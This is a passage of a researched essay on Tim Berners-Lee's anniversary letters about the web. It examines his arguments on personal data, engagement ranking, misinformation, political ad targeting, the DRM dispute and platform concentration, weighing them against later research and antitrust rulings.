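# Tim Berners-Lee's open letters on the web's anniversaries, 2017 to 2024

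## The web, its inventor and the anniversary letters

Tim Berners-Lee is the British computer scientist who invented the World Wide Web in 1989 while working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He counts 12 March as the web's birthday, and on that day he has published open letters about what has gone wrong with the web and who should repair it. He published one each year from 2017 to 2021 and another in 2024. The letters are short and written for the general public, but they leave a good deal unexplained, such as why the man who invented the web has no power to change it and how a company that charges its users nothing can grow rich.

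### The 1989 proposal and the 1993 release

The internet is the network that connects computers, and the web is a body of linked documents that runs on it, as email does, though people often use the two words interchangeably. In a 2014 speech excerpted on W3C's *News and Updates* page, Berners-Lee recalled that the internet had already been running for 20 years, with mail, news and remote login, when he proposed the web. The distinction helps in reading the letters, because he often complains at once about problems of the internet, such as the price of mobile data, and problems of the web, such as what Facebook shows its users.

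The proposal addressed the loss of information at CERN. The laboratory had several thousand people, many of whom stayed about two years and took much of what they knew with them. In *Information Management*, Berners-Lee (1989) told his managers that often someone had written the information down but nobody could find it. The systems of the day stored documents in trees, like folders inside folders, and a reader who reached the end of the wrong branch had to go back and start again. Keywords were little better, since two people never chose the same ones. He proposed hypertext, in which any note can link to any other without a fixed hierarchy. In 1980 he had written a small program of this kind, Enquire, to keep track of software at the laboratory.

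Two of Berners-Lee's requirements shaped the web's later development. Existing systems had to be able to join "without requiring any central control or coordination". The software that stored documents also had to be separate from the software that displayed them, with a well-defined interface between the two, so that anyone could write a new browser or set up a new server without rebuilding the rest.

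He also listed "non requirements", among them copyright enforcement and data security, because exchanging information mattered more than secrecy at CERN. He wrote that systems for authorisation and accounting were conceivable, but he did not propose any. This was sensible for a physics laboratory, but it meant the plan included no way to charge readers for a page, which may partly explain why so many web businesses later turned to advertising.

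CERN's *First outline of the World Wide Web* describes the document, on which Berners-Lee's boss, Mike Sendall, wrote "Vague but exciting". According to Scientific American (2014), it then went no further for 14 months, until Berners-Lee sent it round again and got permission to work on it. In November 1990 he and a colleague, Robert Cailliau, wrote a formal version. By Christmas, according to CERN's *World Wide Web at 35* (2024), he had the main parts working: HTML, the format of a page; HTTP, the rules a browser uses to request a page from a server; the URL, a page's address; and the first server and browser.

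The web's birthday, 12 March 1989, is partly a convention. Berners-Lee and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, both give that date, but his proposal is dated only "March 1989". CERN celebrated the twentieth anniversary on 13 March, as Scientific American pointed out.

CERN released the web's software into the public domain on 30 April 1993. Berners-Lee (2014) recalls in *On the 25th anniversary of the web* that it did so "after much urging", and promised that nobody would ever owe royalties for the technology. Anyone could now write a browser or build a business on the web without a licence or a fee. He credits the decision with bringing in the tens of thousands of people who built the web. But CERN also gave up the control that a licence would have provided. Google and Facebook later needed no permission from CERN or Berners-Lee, who had no licence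 terms to enforce against them.

### Where Berners-Lee writes from

Instead, he has a reputation and a series of positions. He founded W3C on 1 October 1994 (van der Hiel, 2019). Twenty years later it had more than 375 member organisations and he was still its director, according to W3C's *The World Celebrates 25 Years of the Web* (2014). A 2003 patent policy ensures that anyone can implement its standards without paying royalties, and in 2023 the consortium relaunched as a public-interest non-profit, according to W3C's *From a humble beginning 35 years ago, the Web is now central* (2024). W3C sets standards for how pages, browsers and servers work together, but it has little control over whether a company that follows them also keeps a file on each of its users.

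Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Foundation, or Web Foundation, with Rosemary Leith. DW's *Berners-Lee* (2020) gives the year as 2009. The foundation campaigned for cheaper internet access and for rights online. In 2014 it had a team of only 20, working with more than 90 partner organisations. It published the anniversary letters until it closed in September 2024, and they were partly publicity for the foundation. The 2017 letter, for example, ends with a request for support, including donations.

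The latest post calls for the most care because Berners-Lee has a commercial interest in one of the remedies he recommends. In 2018 he co-founded Inrupt, a company that builds products on Solid, his specification for personal data stores under their owners' control. *Marking the Web's 35th Birthday* (Berners-Lee, 2024) presents Solid as part of the solution and does not mention Inrupt. The Web Foundation's copy closes with his name and the date, so its readers would not have learned of the connection there. The connection was public, however, and he signs the copy on HealthManagement.org as Inrupt's co-founder and chief technology officer. In his favour, he was already suggesting personal "data pods" in March 2017, before the company launched.

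### How an advertising-funded platform works

Most of what Berners-Lee objects to happens on platforms, which are large services such as Facebook or Google Search that many people use to find and share what is on the web. He describes their business most fully in the first letter, *Three challenges for the web, according to its inventor* (2017). He writes as a critic, but the companies and their critics agree on the outline of what he describes.

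The company gives its service away because each additional user is another person it can show advertisements to. In return, the user agrees to let it collect data. Berners-Lee does not think people mind this much in principle. He dislikes that the terms are "all or nothing", so a user cannot accept the service but refuse, say, the passing of data to third parties.

The company then records what the user does, such as what they search for, what they click on and how long they watch a video. It keeps these records in what Berners-Lee calls a silo, a store of personal data that one company holds and that the people it describes cannot easily see, move or reuse. The company's software uses the records to build a profile, which is a set of estimates of the person's age, location, interests and likely clicks.

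The profile has two uses, which lead to different complaints. One is to decide the order in which a user sees things. A social network has far more posts available than anyone could read, so its software estimates how likely the user is to click on, watch or reply to each one, and puts the most likely ones at the top. This is called engagement ranking. In its simplest form, it ignores whether a post is true, so a false story ranks above a dull correction if it is startling enough to attract more clicks.

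The other use is targeted advertising, which means showing people different advertisements based on data held about them. To see why the profiles are worth money, suppose, with invented figures, that a shoe shop will pay $1 for each click on its advertisement and a bank will pay $3. The profiles suggest that Anna is 4% likely to click on the shoes and 1% likely to click on the bank, so showing her the shoes earns the platform 4 cents on average and showing her the bank earns 3. Her neighbour Ben is 0.5% likely to click on the shoes and 3% likely to click on the bank, so the shoes would earn half a cent and the bank 9 cents. The platform therefore shows Anna the shoes and Ben the bank. A company that could not tell them apart would do best to show both of them the bank, and would lose an average of one cent each time Anna looked at the page. Real advertising auctions are more elaborate, but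 they use a similar calculation, multiplying the price of a click by the chance of getting one. Because this happens billions of times a day, the extra cent is a reason to collect as much data as possible.

A user who finds the ranking absorbing stays longer, sees more advertisements and leaves more data, which improves both sets of estimates. A new competitor starts without this data. In *The web is under threat. Join us and fight for it*, Berners-Lee (2018) criticizes this as one of the dominant platforms' advantages.

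He writes that these sites earn more "when we click on the links they show us". That is literally true of advertisements that advertisers pay for by the click. A click on an ordinary post or news story brings in nothing itself, but it keeps the user on the site, where there are more advertisements to see. The model also fits some platforms better than others. Someone who types "running shoes" into a search engine has already shown an interest, and an advertiser can respond to those two words without a profile. A social network has no such search to go on, so it depends much more on what it has recorded about the user.

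### The message of 2014

Three years before the first letter, Berners-Lee marked the web's 25th anniversary in a more celebratory mood. His best-known text from that week is a guest post on Google's blog, in which he recalled the 1993 release. He said that about 40% of the world's people were using the web, and that it had generated trillions of dollars of economic value and helped new movements for democracy. He credited its success to a decentralised design in which nobody needs to ask for permission.

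He listed his worries as questions, asking how the other 60% would get online, whether the web could support every language and culture and not just the dominant ones, and how the public could hold to account "the groups that can spy on the net". The last question was topical because Edward Snowden had begun to disclose the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programmes nine months earlier. As a remedy, he asked for a digital bill of rights in every country. When an interviewer pressed him about the threats, he replied that users might have to take to the streets, as they had against earlier copyright enforcement measures. But NBC Bay Area's *Happy 25th Birthday to the World Wide Web* quotes him as concluding, "On balance? I am optimistic."

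There is little about platforms in the anniversary material. In the Google post, Berners-Lee asked whether we would let others "package and restrict our online experience", which could refer to social networks, but equally to network operators or app stores. In a second message, written for the anniversary's website and reposted by Innovation Toronto, he asked who has the right to collect and use personal data, and under what rules. The joint press release from W3C and the Web Foundation contains a line about "walled gardens", closed services whose owners decide what may come in. Berners-Lee did not mention advertising or misinformation in either of his messages, or criticise any company by name. The organisers used social media mainly as a place for birthday greetings, and Twitter and Yahoo were among the sponsors.

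Berners-Lee asked whether the web had "tended to bring us together or polarized discourse" in his *Statement from Sir Tim Berners-Lee on the 25th Anniversary of the Web*, written for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. But he thought a new Pew survey could "put to bed" the question of whether people feel that the internet brings them together or isolates them.

In March 2017 Berners-Lee wrote that three "new trends" had increasingly worried him over the previous 12 months. He had already raised one of them, the loss of control over personal data, in 2014 as an open question about rules. In 2017 he tied it to how websites make money.

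### The letters

Counting from 2017, Silicon UK's *Sir Tim Berners-Lee Slams Tech Giants On Web's 29th Birthday* called the 2018 letter his second. *30 years on, what's next #ForTheWeb?* (2019) promoted the Contract for the Web, a set of principles for governments, companies and citizens. *Why the web needs to work for women and girls* (2020) focused on harassment. He and Leith signed the 2021 letter, and Bett, which runs education technology shows, reposted it as *Connectivity is the backbone to ensuring equality of access to education* (2021).

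| Year | Anniversary | Title | Signed by | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 28th | *Three challenges for the web, according to its inventor* | Berners-Lee | Personal data, misinformation, political advertising |
| 2018 | 29th | *The web is under threat. Join us and fight for it* | Berners-Lee | The power of a few platforms; people still offline |
| 2019 | 30th | *30 years on, what's next #ForTheWeb?* | Berners-Lee | Causes of the web's dysfunction; the Contract for the Web |
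| 2020 | 31st | *Why the web needs to work for women and girls* | Berners-Lee | Harassment and inequality online |
| 2021 | 32nd | *Connectivity is the backbone to ensuring equality of access to education* (Bett's heading) | Leith and Berners-Lee | Young people without internet access |
| 2024 | 35th | *Marking the Web's 35th Birthday* | Berners-Lee | Concentrated power, the market in personal data, AI |

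Berners-Lee's yearly letters seem to have ended in 2021. The anniversary letter that W3C (2022) announced the following March was by its chief executive, Jeff Jaffe. In 2024, Berners-Lee referred back to the warning he had given five years earlier, when the web turned 30.

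## The 2017 letter: personal data, misinformation and political advertising

Berners-Lee published the first of the yearly letters on 12 March 2017, four months after Donald Trump's election had set off a long argument about fake news on Facebook. In it he worries that people have lost control of their personal data, that misinformation spreads too easily, and that hardly anyone can check what political campaigns advertise online. These concerns appear under separate headings but form one argument. Platforms use the data they collect to rank content by engagement, which helps startling falsehoods to spread, and campaigns pay to use the same data to tell different voters different things.

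### How the three worries connect

Berners-Lee's complaint about personal data is milder than its heading suggests. He objects to all-or-nothing terms of service, but he mostly regrets that people miss out on the benefits they could get from their data if they controlled it themselves.

Berners-Lee is much angrier about governments. He writes that they get at the data companies collect to sell products through "collaboration with - or coercion of - companies". In repressive countries the police may arrest bloggers, or worse. He also objects to mass surveillance by governments that mean well, because people who think they are being watched stop looking up sensitive subjects such as their health, sexuality or religion, even if nobody would have punished them for it. He complains of "extreme laws" without naming any. One possible example is Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, passed the previous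 November, which allowed the government to make internet providers keep a year's records of the sites their customers visited, regardless of how Facebook stored its data.

An invented example shows how far engagement ranking can favour a false story. Suppose a rumour and a dull correction compete for the top place in a feed that 100,000 people will open today. The software first shows each post to a different 1,000 people. The rumour gets 60 clicks and the correction gets 20, so the software shows the rumour to the remaining 98,000. The platform gets about 5,960 clicks in total, compared with 4,000 if it had split the audience evenly. The rumour got three times as many clicks in the trial but reached 99 times as many people, 99,000 against 1,000. A real feed has many places and differs from person to person, so the correction would move down the page but not disappear completely.

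The software in this example used only a count of clicks and no personal data. Profiles help predict who will like a particular rumour, but a feed without them would still favour it. This is a weak point in the letter, because giving people control of their data might do little about misinformation.

Political advertising depends more directly on the profiles. Opponents and journalists can see a candidate's promise on television and object to it, but a targeted advertisement may reach only the people the campaign expects to like it, so the campaign can promise something else to their neighbours. "Is that democratic?" Berners-Lee asks. He also mentions suggestions that some campaigns had used advertisements to send voters to fake news sites or to keep them away from the polls.

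### The remedies

Berners-Lee wants web companies to agree to a fairer balance on personal data, using pods "if needed", which are personal data stores that their owners control. He also suggests that sites explore subscriptions and micropayments, which are very small payments for, say, a single article. Of his remedies, this one comes closest to the root cause, because a site funded by readers' fees gains less from each extra click. He proposes challenging surveillance laws in court if necessary. He wants more transparency about how algorithms make important decisions, perhaps with a set of common principles, and he wants lawmakers to close the "internet blind spot" in the rules for political campaigns.

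Of the three problems, Berners-Lee asks for the least on misinformation. He wants the public to encourage "gatekeepers such as Google and Facebook to continue their efforts", and he opposes any central body that would decide what is true. His opposition is understandable, since he has just described governments that jail bloggers. But his approach relies on companies that, by his own account, make money from whatever people click on.

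According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), which covers 5.2 million posts by 40 news organisations, users' reactions to news on Facebook fell by 78% over those years, and most steeply for low-quality sources, while reactions to other pages rose. After Facebook reversed its policy in 2025, reactions to news rose again, most of all for low-quality sources. The company was evidently able to reduce the spread of poor news, but the reduction depended on a policy it could reverse.

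### Whether false news spreads faster

Berners-Lee writes that most people find news and information on the web through a handful of social media sites and search engines. Social media was a smaller part of this than he may have thought, since 14% of Americans called it their most important source of election news around the 2016 election. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quarter of American adults now name it as their primary source of news.

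Berners-Lee's claim that misinformation spreads "like wildfire" combines two ideas, that people respond more to bad information and that engagement ranking then multiplies the response. There is good evidence for the first. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) examined more than 10 million posts on seven platforms. They compared posts by the same user so that a famous account could not distort the result. On every platform, users' links to lower-quality news drew more engagement on average than their links to higher-quality news.

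But they found this even where no algorithm ranked the posts, which suggests that users' own tastes are responsible. Higher-quality news was also far more common and drew much more engagement in total. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) reports that posts got somewhat more views when they linked to outlets that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, scored as more reliable (correlations of 0.21 and 0.24 in its two samples). This does not contradict Mosleh and colleagues, since reliable outlets may start with larger audiences, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that false news crowds out reliable news.

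The best-known older study, by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral in 2018, also fits this. It followed about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false as they spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False stories were 70% more likely to be passed on, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Twitter introduced its feed algorithm only in 2016, so for most of that period false news spread faster than true news without one. The researchers also found that bots spread true and false stories at about the same rate, which counts against the letter's claim about "armies of bots".

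Ranking can still make matters worse. The clearest account of how comes from Twitter, now X, which in March 2023 published much of the code that orders its main feed, the kind of transparency Berners-Lee asked for. The software predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. In the published version a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.

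In another invented example, an outrageous claim has a 40% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.135 = 0.435. A careful article with chances of 10%, 2% and 2.5% scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.338 = 0.408. The claim ranks higher even though the article is two and a half times as likely to get a reply, because when the terms are added, quick reactions can make up for a lack of considered ones.

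Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that this substitution favours unreliable sources. In their collection of posts about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sites, against 46% for high-credibility sites, when total engagement was the same. They rebuilt X's ranking in a simulation and found that altering the weights did little good and sometimes widened the gap. Holding a post back until the software predicted enough replies and quotations worked better, shifting attention away from low-credibility posts without reducing overall engagement.

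Li and Gao ran a simulation without access to X's own records. A reply is also only a rough sign of thought. X has moved in the opposite direction, cutting the weight of a reply to 5 in August 2026. If the other weights stayed the same, the outrageous claim in the example would now score 0.35 and the article 0.195.

### Feed ranking and polarisation

Berners-Lee also worried about stories "designed to appeal to our biases". Researchers have mostly tested this concern by measuring affective polarisation, or how much people dislike supporters of the other party. They ask Americans to rate each party's supporters on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 and calculate the difference between the two ratings.

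The first large experiments on social media feeds and polarisation took place during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. But the experiments removed features that people had already used for years, so the results were weaker evidence in the platforms' favour than they seemed.

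Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, chosen at random. As on Facebook, switching the algorithm off did not change people's politics, but switching it on did. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Their dislike of the other party did not change. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following when it was off, so switching back later would not undo the effect.

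In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and moved those posts up or down people's feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts for ten days narrowed the thermometer gap by about 2 degrees.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025 they used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, comparing five rankings with a control group. Some of the rankings favoured posts that might appeal across party lines, and one added stories from 95 reliable news outlets. On average the gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees, equal to roughly two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation.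 But their full index changed by only 0.027 standard deviations, and support for political violence did not fall. Even the people who got the extra news did not know more about current affairs at the end. The researchers could not alter what people saw on their phones, though, so a platform that changed its own ranking might achieve more.

Their results are most useful for testing Berners-Lee's account of how platforms earn money. If he is right, a healthier feed should reduce platforms' revenue. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Users also rated their experience slightly worse. The trade-off therefore exists on some platforms but is small, and X's own ranking was apparently not the best one for keeping people on X.

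Two laboratory studies look at the mechanism more closely. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested rankings that changed as participants clicked, and found that rewarding engagement and personalising the results together polarised the audience more than a neutral ranking did. In a separate experiment on how groups form beliefs, simple changes to the ranking made those beliefs more accurate and less polarised, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. Jason Burton and his colleagues, who ran that experiment, doubt that platforms will adopt such rankings voluntarily and suggest that governments may have to step in.

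### Fifty thousand advertisements a day

The letter says that campaigns may have shown as many as 50,000 variations of advertisements on Facebook every day during the 2016 election, a figure Berners-Lee attributes only to "one source". In November 2016, Engadget's *Trump's Facebook focus helped him win the election* (2016) had already reported, citing Wired, that Trump's digital team ran 40,000 to 50,000 variants a day. So the letter gives the top of that range, and the range describes only one campaign.

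Brad Parscale, Trump's digital director, later gave similar numbers. In October 2017 he put the campaign's average day at 50,000 to 60,000 advertisements, in CBS News' *Facebook "embeds," Russia and the Trump campaign's secret weapon*. A year later he put the total between the party convention and election day at over 5.9 million, in Frontline's *Brad Parscale, Trump's 2020 Campaign Manager, Calls Facebook Ad Policy "A Gift"* (2018). That is about 54,000 a day over roughly 110 days, which is consistent with his earlier figure, though Parscale had good reason to make his operation sound formidable.

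Parscale explained that his software changed colours and single words automatically, because some people prefer a green button to a blue one or would rather "contribute" than "donate", so the 50,000 variations were not 50,000 different messages. This is ordinary marketing practice and does not endanger democracy. But he also showed CBS News three advertisements with nearly the same design, about tax, childcare and energy, and agreed that the campaign might send one to 11 Elm Street and another to 13 Elm Street. Berners-Lee was right that a campaign could send different messages to different people, although these three did not conflict. Parscale argued that a campaign could not get away with saying something outrageous in private, since people would share it.

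The most serious allegation, that the campaign tried to suppress votes, remains unsettled. In October 2016 an unnamed Trump campaign official told Bloomberg that it had three "voter suppression operations" under way, aimed at white liberals, young women and African Americans. Parscale told Frontline he was nearly certain that the campaign had not targeted African Americans.

It is also doubtful whether such advertising works. Stray and colleagues note that one of the Meta experiments removed political advertisements from people's feeds before the 2020 election, with no measurable effect on political attitudes. Berners-Lee made the better argument for regulation, that the public ought to be able to see what a candidate promises to whom.

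Facebook partly did this in 2018, after finding that Russian operatives had spent about $100,000 on political advertisements and fake groups. It added "paid for by" labels and opened a searchable archive. Parscale called the change "kind of like a gift" because everyone could now see his advertisements for free.

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires every political advertisement to carry a label and a notice stating the sponsor, the sum paid and the election or law concerned. Online, campaigns may target people only with data that those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising, and may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinion. These rules are close to what Berners-Lee wanted, and they also cover the data used to target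 the advertisements.

Google announced in November 2024, and Meta in July 2025, that they would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect, because they considered the rules too difficult to apply. Candidates can still post on Facebook for free, but engagement ranking partly determines who sees those posts.

The law is weaker elsewhere. Since 2023, the US Federal Election Commission has required campaigns to say who paid for advertisements they place on other people's websites and apps, and Britain has required a similar notice on digital campaign material. Neither rule limits how a campaign may target voters.

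### The copy-protection dispute

Some readers thought the letter had left out a threat for which Berners-Lee was partly responsible. W3C was then standardising Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which let a web page play encrypted films through copy-protection software (digital rights management, or DRM) in the browser. As W3C (2016) explained in a fact sheet on EME, its director rules on formal objections to its standards. Berners-Lee was the director, so he could not excuse himself by pointing out that nobody controls the web.

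Two days after the letter was published, a reader calling himself angdraug complained on the Linux news site LWN that the letter ignored how DRM entrenches walled gardens. He argued that a company selling protected films has to know who its customers are, which encourages it to track them. Another reader replied that advertisers want as many people as possible to see their material, and that walled gardens do not need DRM. The reply seems right about the letter's main subject, since a Facebook post or a page of search results can be free to copy and still earn money from its readers' data.

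Berners-Lee had defended EME in February 2017 in *On EME in HTML5*, a post on W3C's website. He argued that W3C had no power to forbid DRM, and that if it refused to help, browser makers would build something similar anyway or film companies would move their customers to apps and set-top boxes. He thought the browser was the safest of these options because it can confine the copy-protection code and limit the data it can collect about the viewer, whereas a phone app can record exactly which parts of a film someone watches. He also wrote that a universal web must have room for things people pay for.

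Berners-Lee conceded that DRM prevents fair use and backup copies. He also conceded that it might leave future generations without usable copies of today's films, so he liked the idea of making studios deposit unencrypted versions with libraries. He admitted that the EME standard does not require browsers to confine the DRM code, although Firefox and Chrome did so.

His critics did not accept that he was powerless. Day Against DRM's *Response to Tim Berners-Lee's defeatist post about DRM in Web standards* mocked the idea, and a commenter on his post quoted the anti-DRM campaigner Zak Rogoff, who argued that a refusal would have weakened DRM in public opinion even without stopping it. The Just Net Coalition, an alliance of civil society groups, wrote to him that billions of people already had "dangerous and opaque DRM code" on their devices without having agreed to it. Other commenters made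 the more practical objection that anyone who writes a new browser needs approval from the companies that supply the decryption software. Berners-Lee had always been proud that people could build a browser without asking permission, and his post does not answer this objection well.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had proposed a compromise. US law can punish researchers who look for security flaws in DRM, and the EFF wanted W3C's members to promise not to use that law against them. According to W3C, an "overwhelming majority" of participants rejected the proposal. Berners-Lee let the work go on.

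He approved EME in July 2017, a decision that Techdirt's *Tim Berners-Lee Sells Out His Creation* (2017) harshly criticized. W3C published the standard that September, and the EFF resigned from the consortium.

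## The letters of 2018 to 2021: concentrated power, incentives and access

In 2017 Berners-Lee encouraged Google and Facebook in their own efforts against misinformation, but a year later he was more doubtful. He wrote that companies "built to maximise profit more than to maximise social good" were making decisions that affected millions of people, and that legal measures might be needed. Five days after he published the letter, newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and the idea of regulating Facebook soon seemed much less unusual.

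### How a few platforms keep their lead

Berners-Lee complained that a few dominant platforms had squeezed out the earlier rich mix of blogs and websites, and that their owners now controlled which ideas people saw. He thought these companies protected their position by buying start-ups and inventions that might threaten them and by hiring the industry's best people, and that their user data gave them a further advantage.

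A platform can profit from buying a rival even at a price that looks absurd. In an invented example, a platform makes $10 billion a year and a start-up has a one in ten chance of catching up with it. If the start-up succeeds, the two will compete for users by showing fewer advertisements, and each will make $3 billion a year. To an ordinary investor, the start-up is worth a tenth of $3 billion, or $300 million a year. The platform would make $7 billion a year less if the start-up caught up, so removing that risk is worth a tenth of $7 billion, or $700 million a year, and it can outbid everyone else. The founders profit from the sale, but users lose the chance of a service with fewer advertisements. The usual examples are Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012, for $1 billion, and WhatsApp in 2014, for about $19 billion.

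Berners-Lee also blamed concentration for making it possible to "weaponise the web at scale", through fake accounts, trending conspiracy theories, interference in elections and thefts of personal data. He did not explain the connection, but someone who learns how to get a story past one ranking system can reach a large part of the public, and a thief who breaks into one large platform gets millions of records. Abuse can also spread without concentration. Spam filled inboxes long before Facebook existed, over an email system that nobody owns. A single owner can also delete a network of fake accounts all at once, which nobody could do across thousands of independent sites. Concentration probably makes abuse more rewarding, but also easier to clean up if the owner wants to.

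He asked for "a legal or regulatory framework that accounts for social objectives", the first time in these letters that he had called for a law covering platforms in general. He was tentative, writing that such a framework "may help" without suggesting what should be in it.

Berners-Lee also attacked two "myths", that advertising is the only business model for online companies and that it is too late to change how platforms operate. The first was false, since Wikipedia was funded by donations and Netflix by subscriptions. It is less clear whether a social network can charge its users, because everyone who refuses to pay makes it less useful to the rest. Meta has sold an ad-free version in Europe since 2023 but has kept the free one.

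To counter the second myth, Berners-Lee compared the web's problems to software bugs, which people create and can fix. The comparison is too favourable to the platforms, because programmers generally want to remove bugs, whereas the features he disliked made money, by his own account. He seems to have seen this difficulty, because he added that changes in the code would follow from new incentives.

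### The forecast of less innovation

Because of these advantages, Berners-Lee expected "the next 20 years to be far less innovative than the last". The 20 years run until 2038, but the first eight have provided evidence against his forecast. In 2018 OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became one of the best-known companies in the world. Some of its former employees founded Anthropic, now one of its main competitors, in 2021. Neither company began with anything like Google's records of what people search for. The Chinese company ByteDance was only beginning to promote TikTok abroad when Berners-Lee wrote, and the app has since become a serious rival to Facebook and YouTube.

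His account of how the big companies behave has held up better. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google did the same with Anthropic. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, and Google paid to license the technology of another, Character.AI, and to rehire its founders. But all eight of the Google researchers who described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 later left the company, most of them for start-ups. Berners-Lee correctly predicted that the largest companies would buy into new technologies, but he was wrong to assume that this would prevent those technologies from emerging.

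### Competition law since 2018

American courts have accepted part of Berners-Lee's argument. Vaheesan (2026) recounts in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that federal judges in two government lawsuits found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the tools that place advertisements on websites. Neither judge broke the company up. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, considers the remedies far too weak for the offences.

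Judge Leonie Brinkema's order in the advertising case became public on 16 September 2026. She refused to make Google sell its advertising businesses and instead limited how far it can favour itself over rival providers, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. The Justice Department praised the order but did not rule out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

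The search case was largely about a way of locking in users that Berners-Lee had not listed. Google pays Apple and others a share of its advertising revenue to make its search engine the default on their devices. The trial judge let the payments continue. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that government lawyers want the appeals court to overturn that decision but uphold the monopoly finding. Google has also appealed, and the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

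The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, lost its case against Meta, which sought to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly, largely because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The commission appealed in January 2026.

The European Union wrote new rules instead of relying on lawsuits. Its Digital Markets Act has bound the largest platforms since March 2024, and it calls their owners "gatekeepers", the word Berners-Lee used. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above a rival's, and they need a user's consent before combining personal data from different services. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app makers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making Europeans choose between personalised advertising and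 paying. The act is mostly about competition, whereas Berners-Lee had asked for rules with social objectives. A companion law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to what he wanted, since it requires the biggest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as harm to elections or children.

### Three causes and three remedies

In his 2019 letter for the web's 30th birthday, which the World Economic Forum reposted as *The web is 30 years old*, Berners-Lee sorted the web's problems into three groups by cause. The first is deliberate malice, such as state-sponsored hacking, crime and harassment. He wrote that nobody can eradicate it, but laws and code can limit it, as they do offline. The second is system design that creates perverse incentives, such as advertising revenue that rewards clickbait and the spread of misinformation. He wrote that these systems need to be redesigned to change the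 incentives. The third is well-meant design with unintended bad effects, such as the outraged and polarised tone of online debate. For these problems he wanted research into existing systems and models of possible new ones.

The scheme is useful because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Prosecuting hackers, for example, will not make clickbait less profitable. But perverse incentives are hard to tell from unintended effects. If software ranks angry posts first because they attract clicks, the angry tone of debate is partly a product of the advertising model, and calling for more research could become an excuse for leaving that model alone. However, feed ranking had only small effects on polarisation in the experiments, so the incentive cannot be the whole explanation.

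"You can't just blame one government, one social network or the human spirit," Berners-Lee wrote, because simple stories lead people to chase symptoms. This is fair up to a point, but particular companies use the business model that rewards clickbait, and he could have named them. He was also trying to get those companies to sign the Contract for the Web. He put the heaviest responsibility on citizens, who he said should vote for politicians who defend an open web and stop clicking "consent" without demanding their rights. Two years earlier he had pointed out that the terms were all or nothing, so a user who objects can do little except go without the service.

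Hamish McRae, a columnist at the Independent, found the three causes "really helpful" but disagreed with much of the rest. Berners-Lee had compared the task to earlier international agreements on human rights, the oceans and outer space. McRae (2019), in *Tim Berners-Lee's warnings about the internet*, replied that those agreements lasted because the great powers supported them, and that China, which blocks many foreign sites, was unlikely to support this one. He argued that people and countries want different things from the web, so "collectively we don't hold the power to change it".

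Berners-Lee gave a partial answer that November, when he told the Associated Press (2019) that international lenders could give lower interest rates to countries that let information flow freely. This might influence a poor country that needs the loan, but it would have little effect on China, which is a major lender itself.

McRae also thought the letter too gloomy. He argued that crime had fallen in most rich countries since the internet arrived, that British politics had been just as bitter in the 1970s, and that more than two billion people had joined Facebook because they wanted to. He added that the Independent had relied mainly on advertising without sacrificing its readers' interests. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because newspaper editors choose the front page and can lead with a dull but important story. Berners-Lee's complaint was about the terms on which people get services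 like Facebook, and he had never denied that people like them.

### The Contract for the Web

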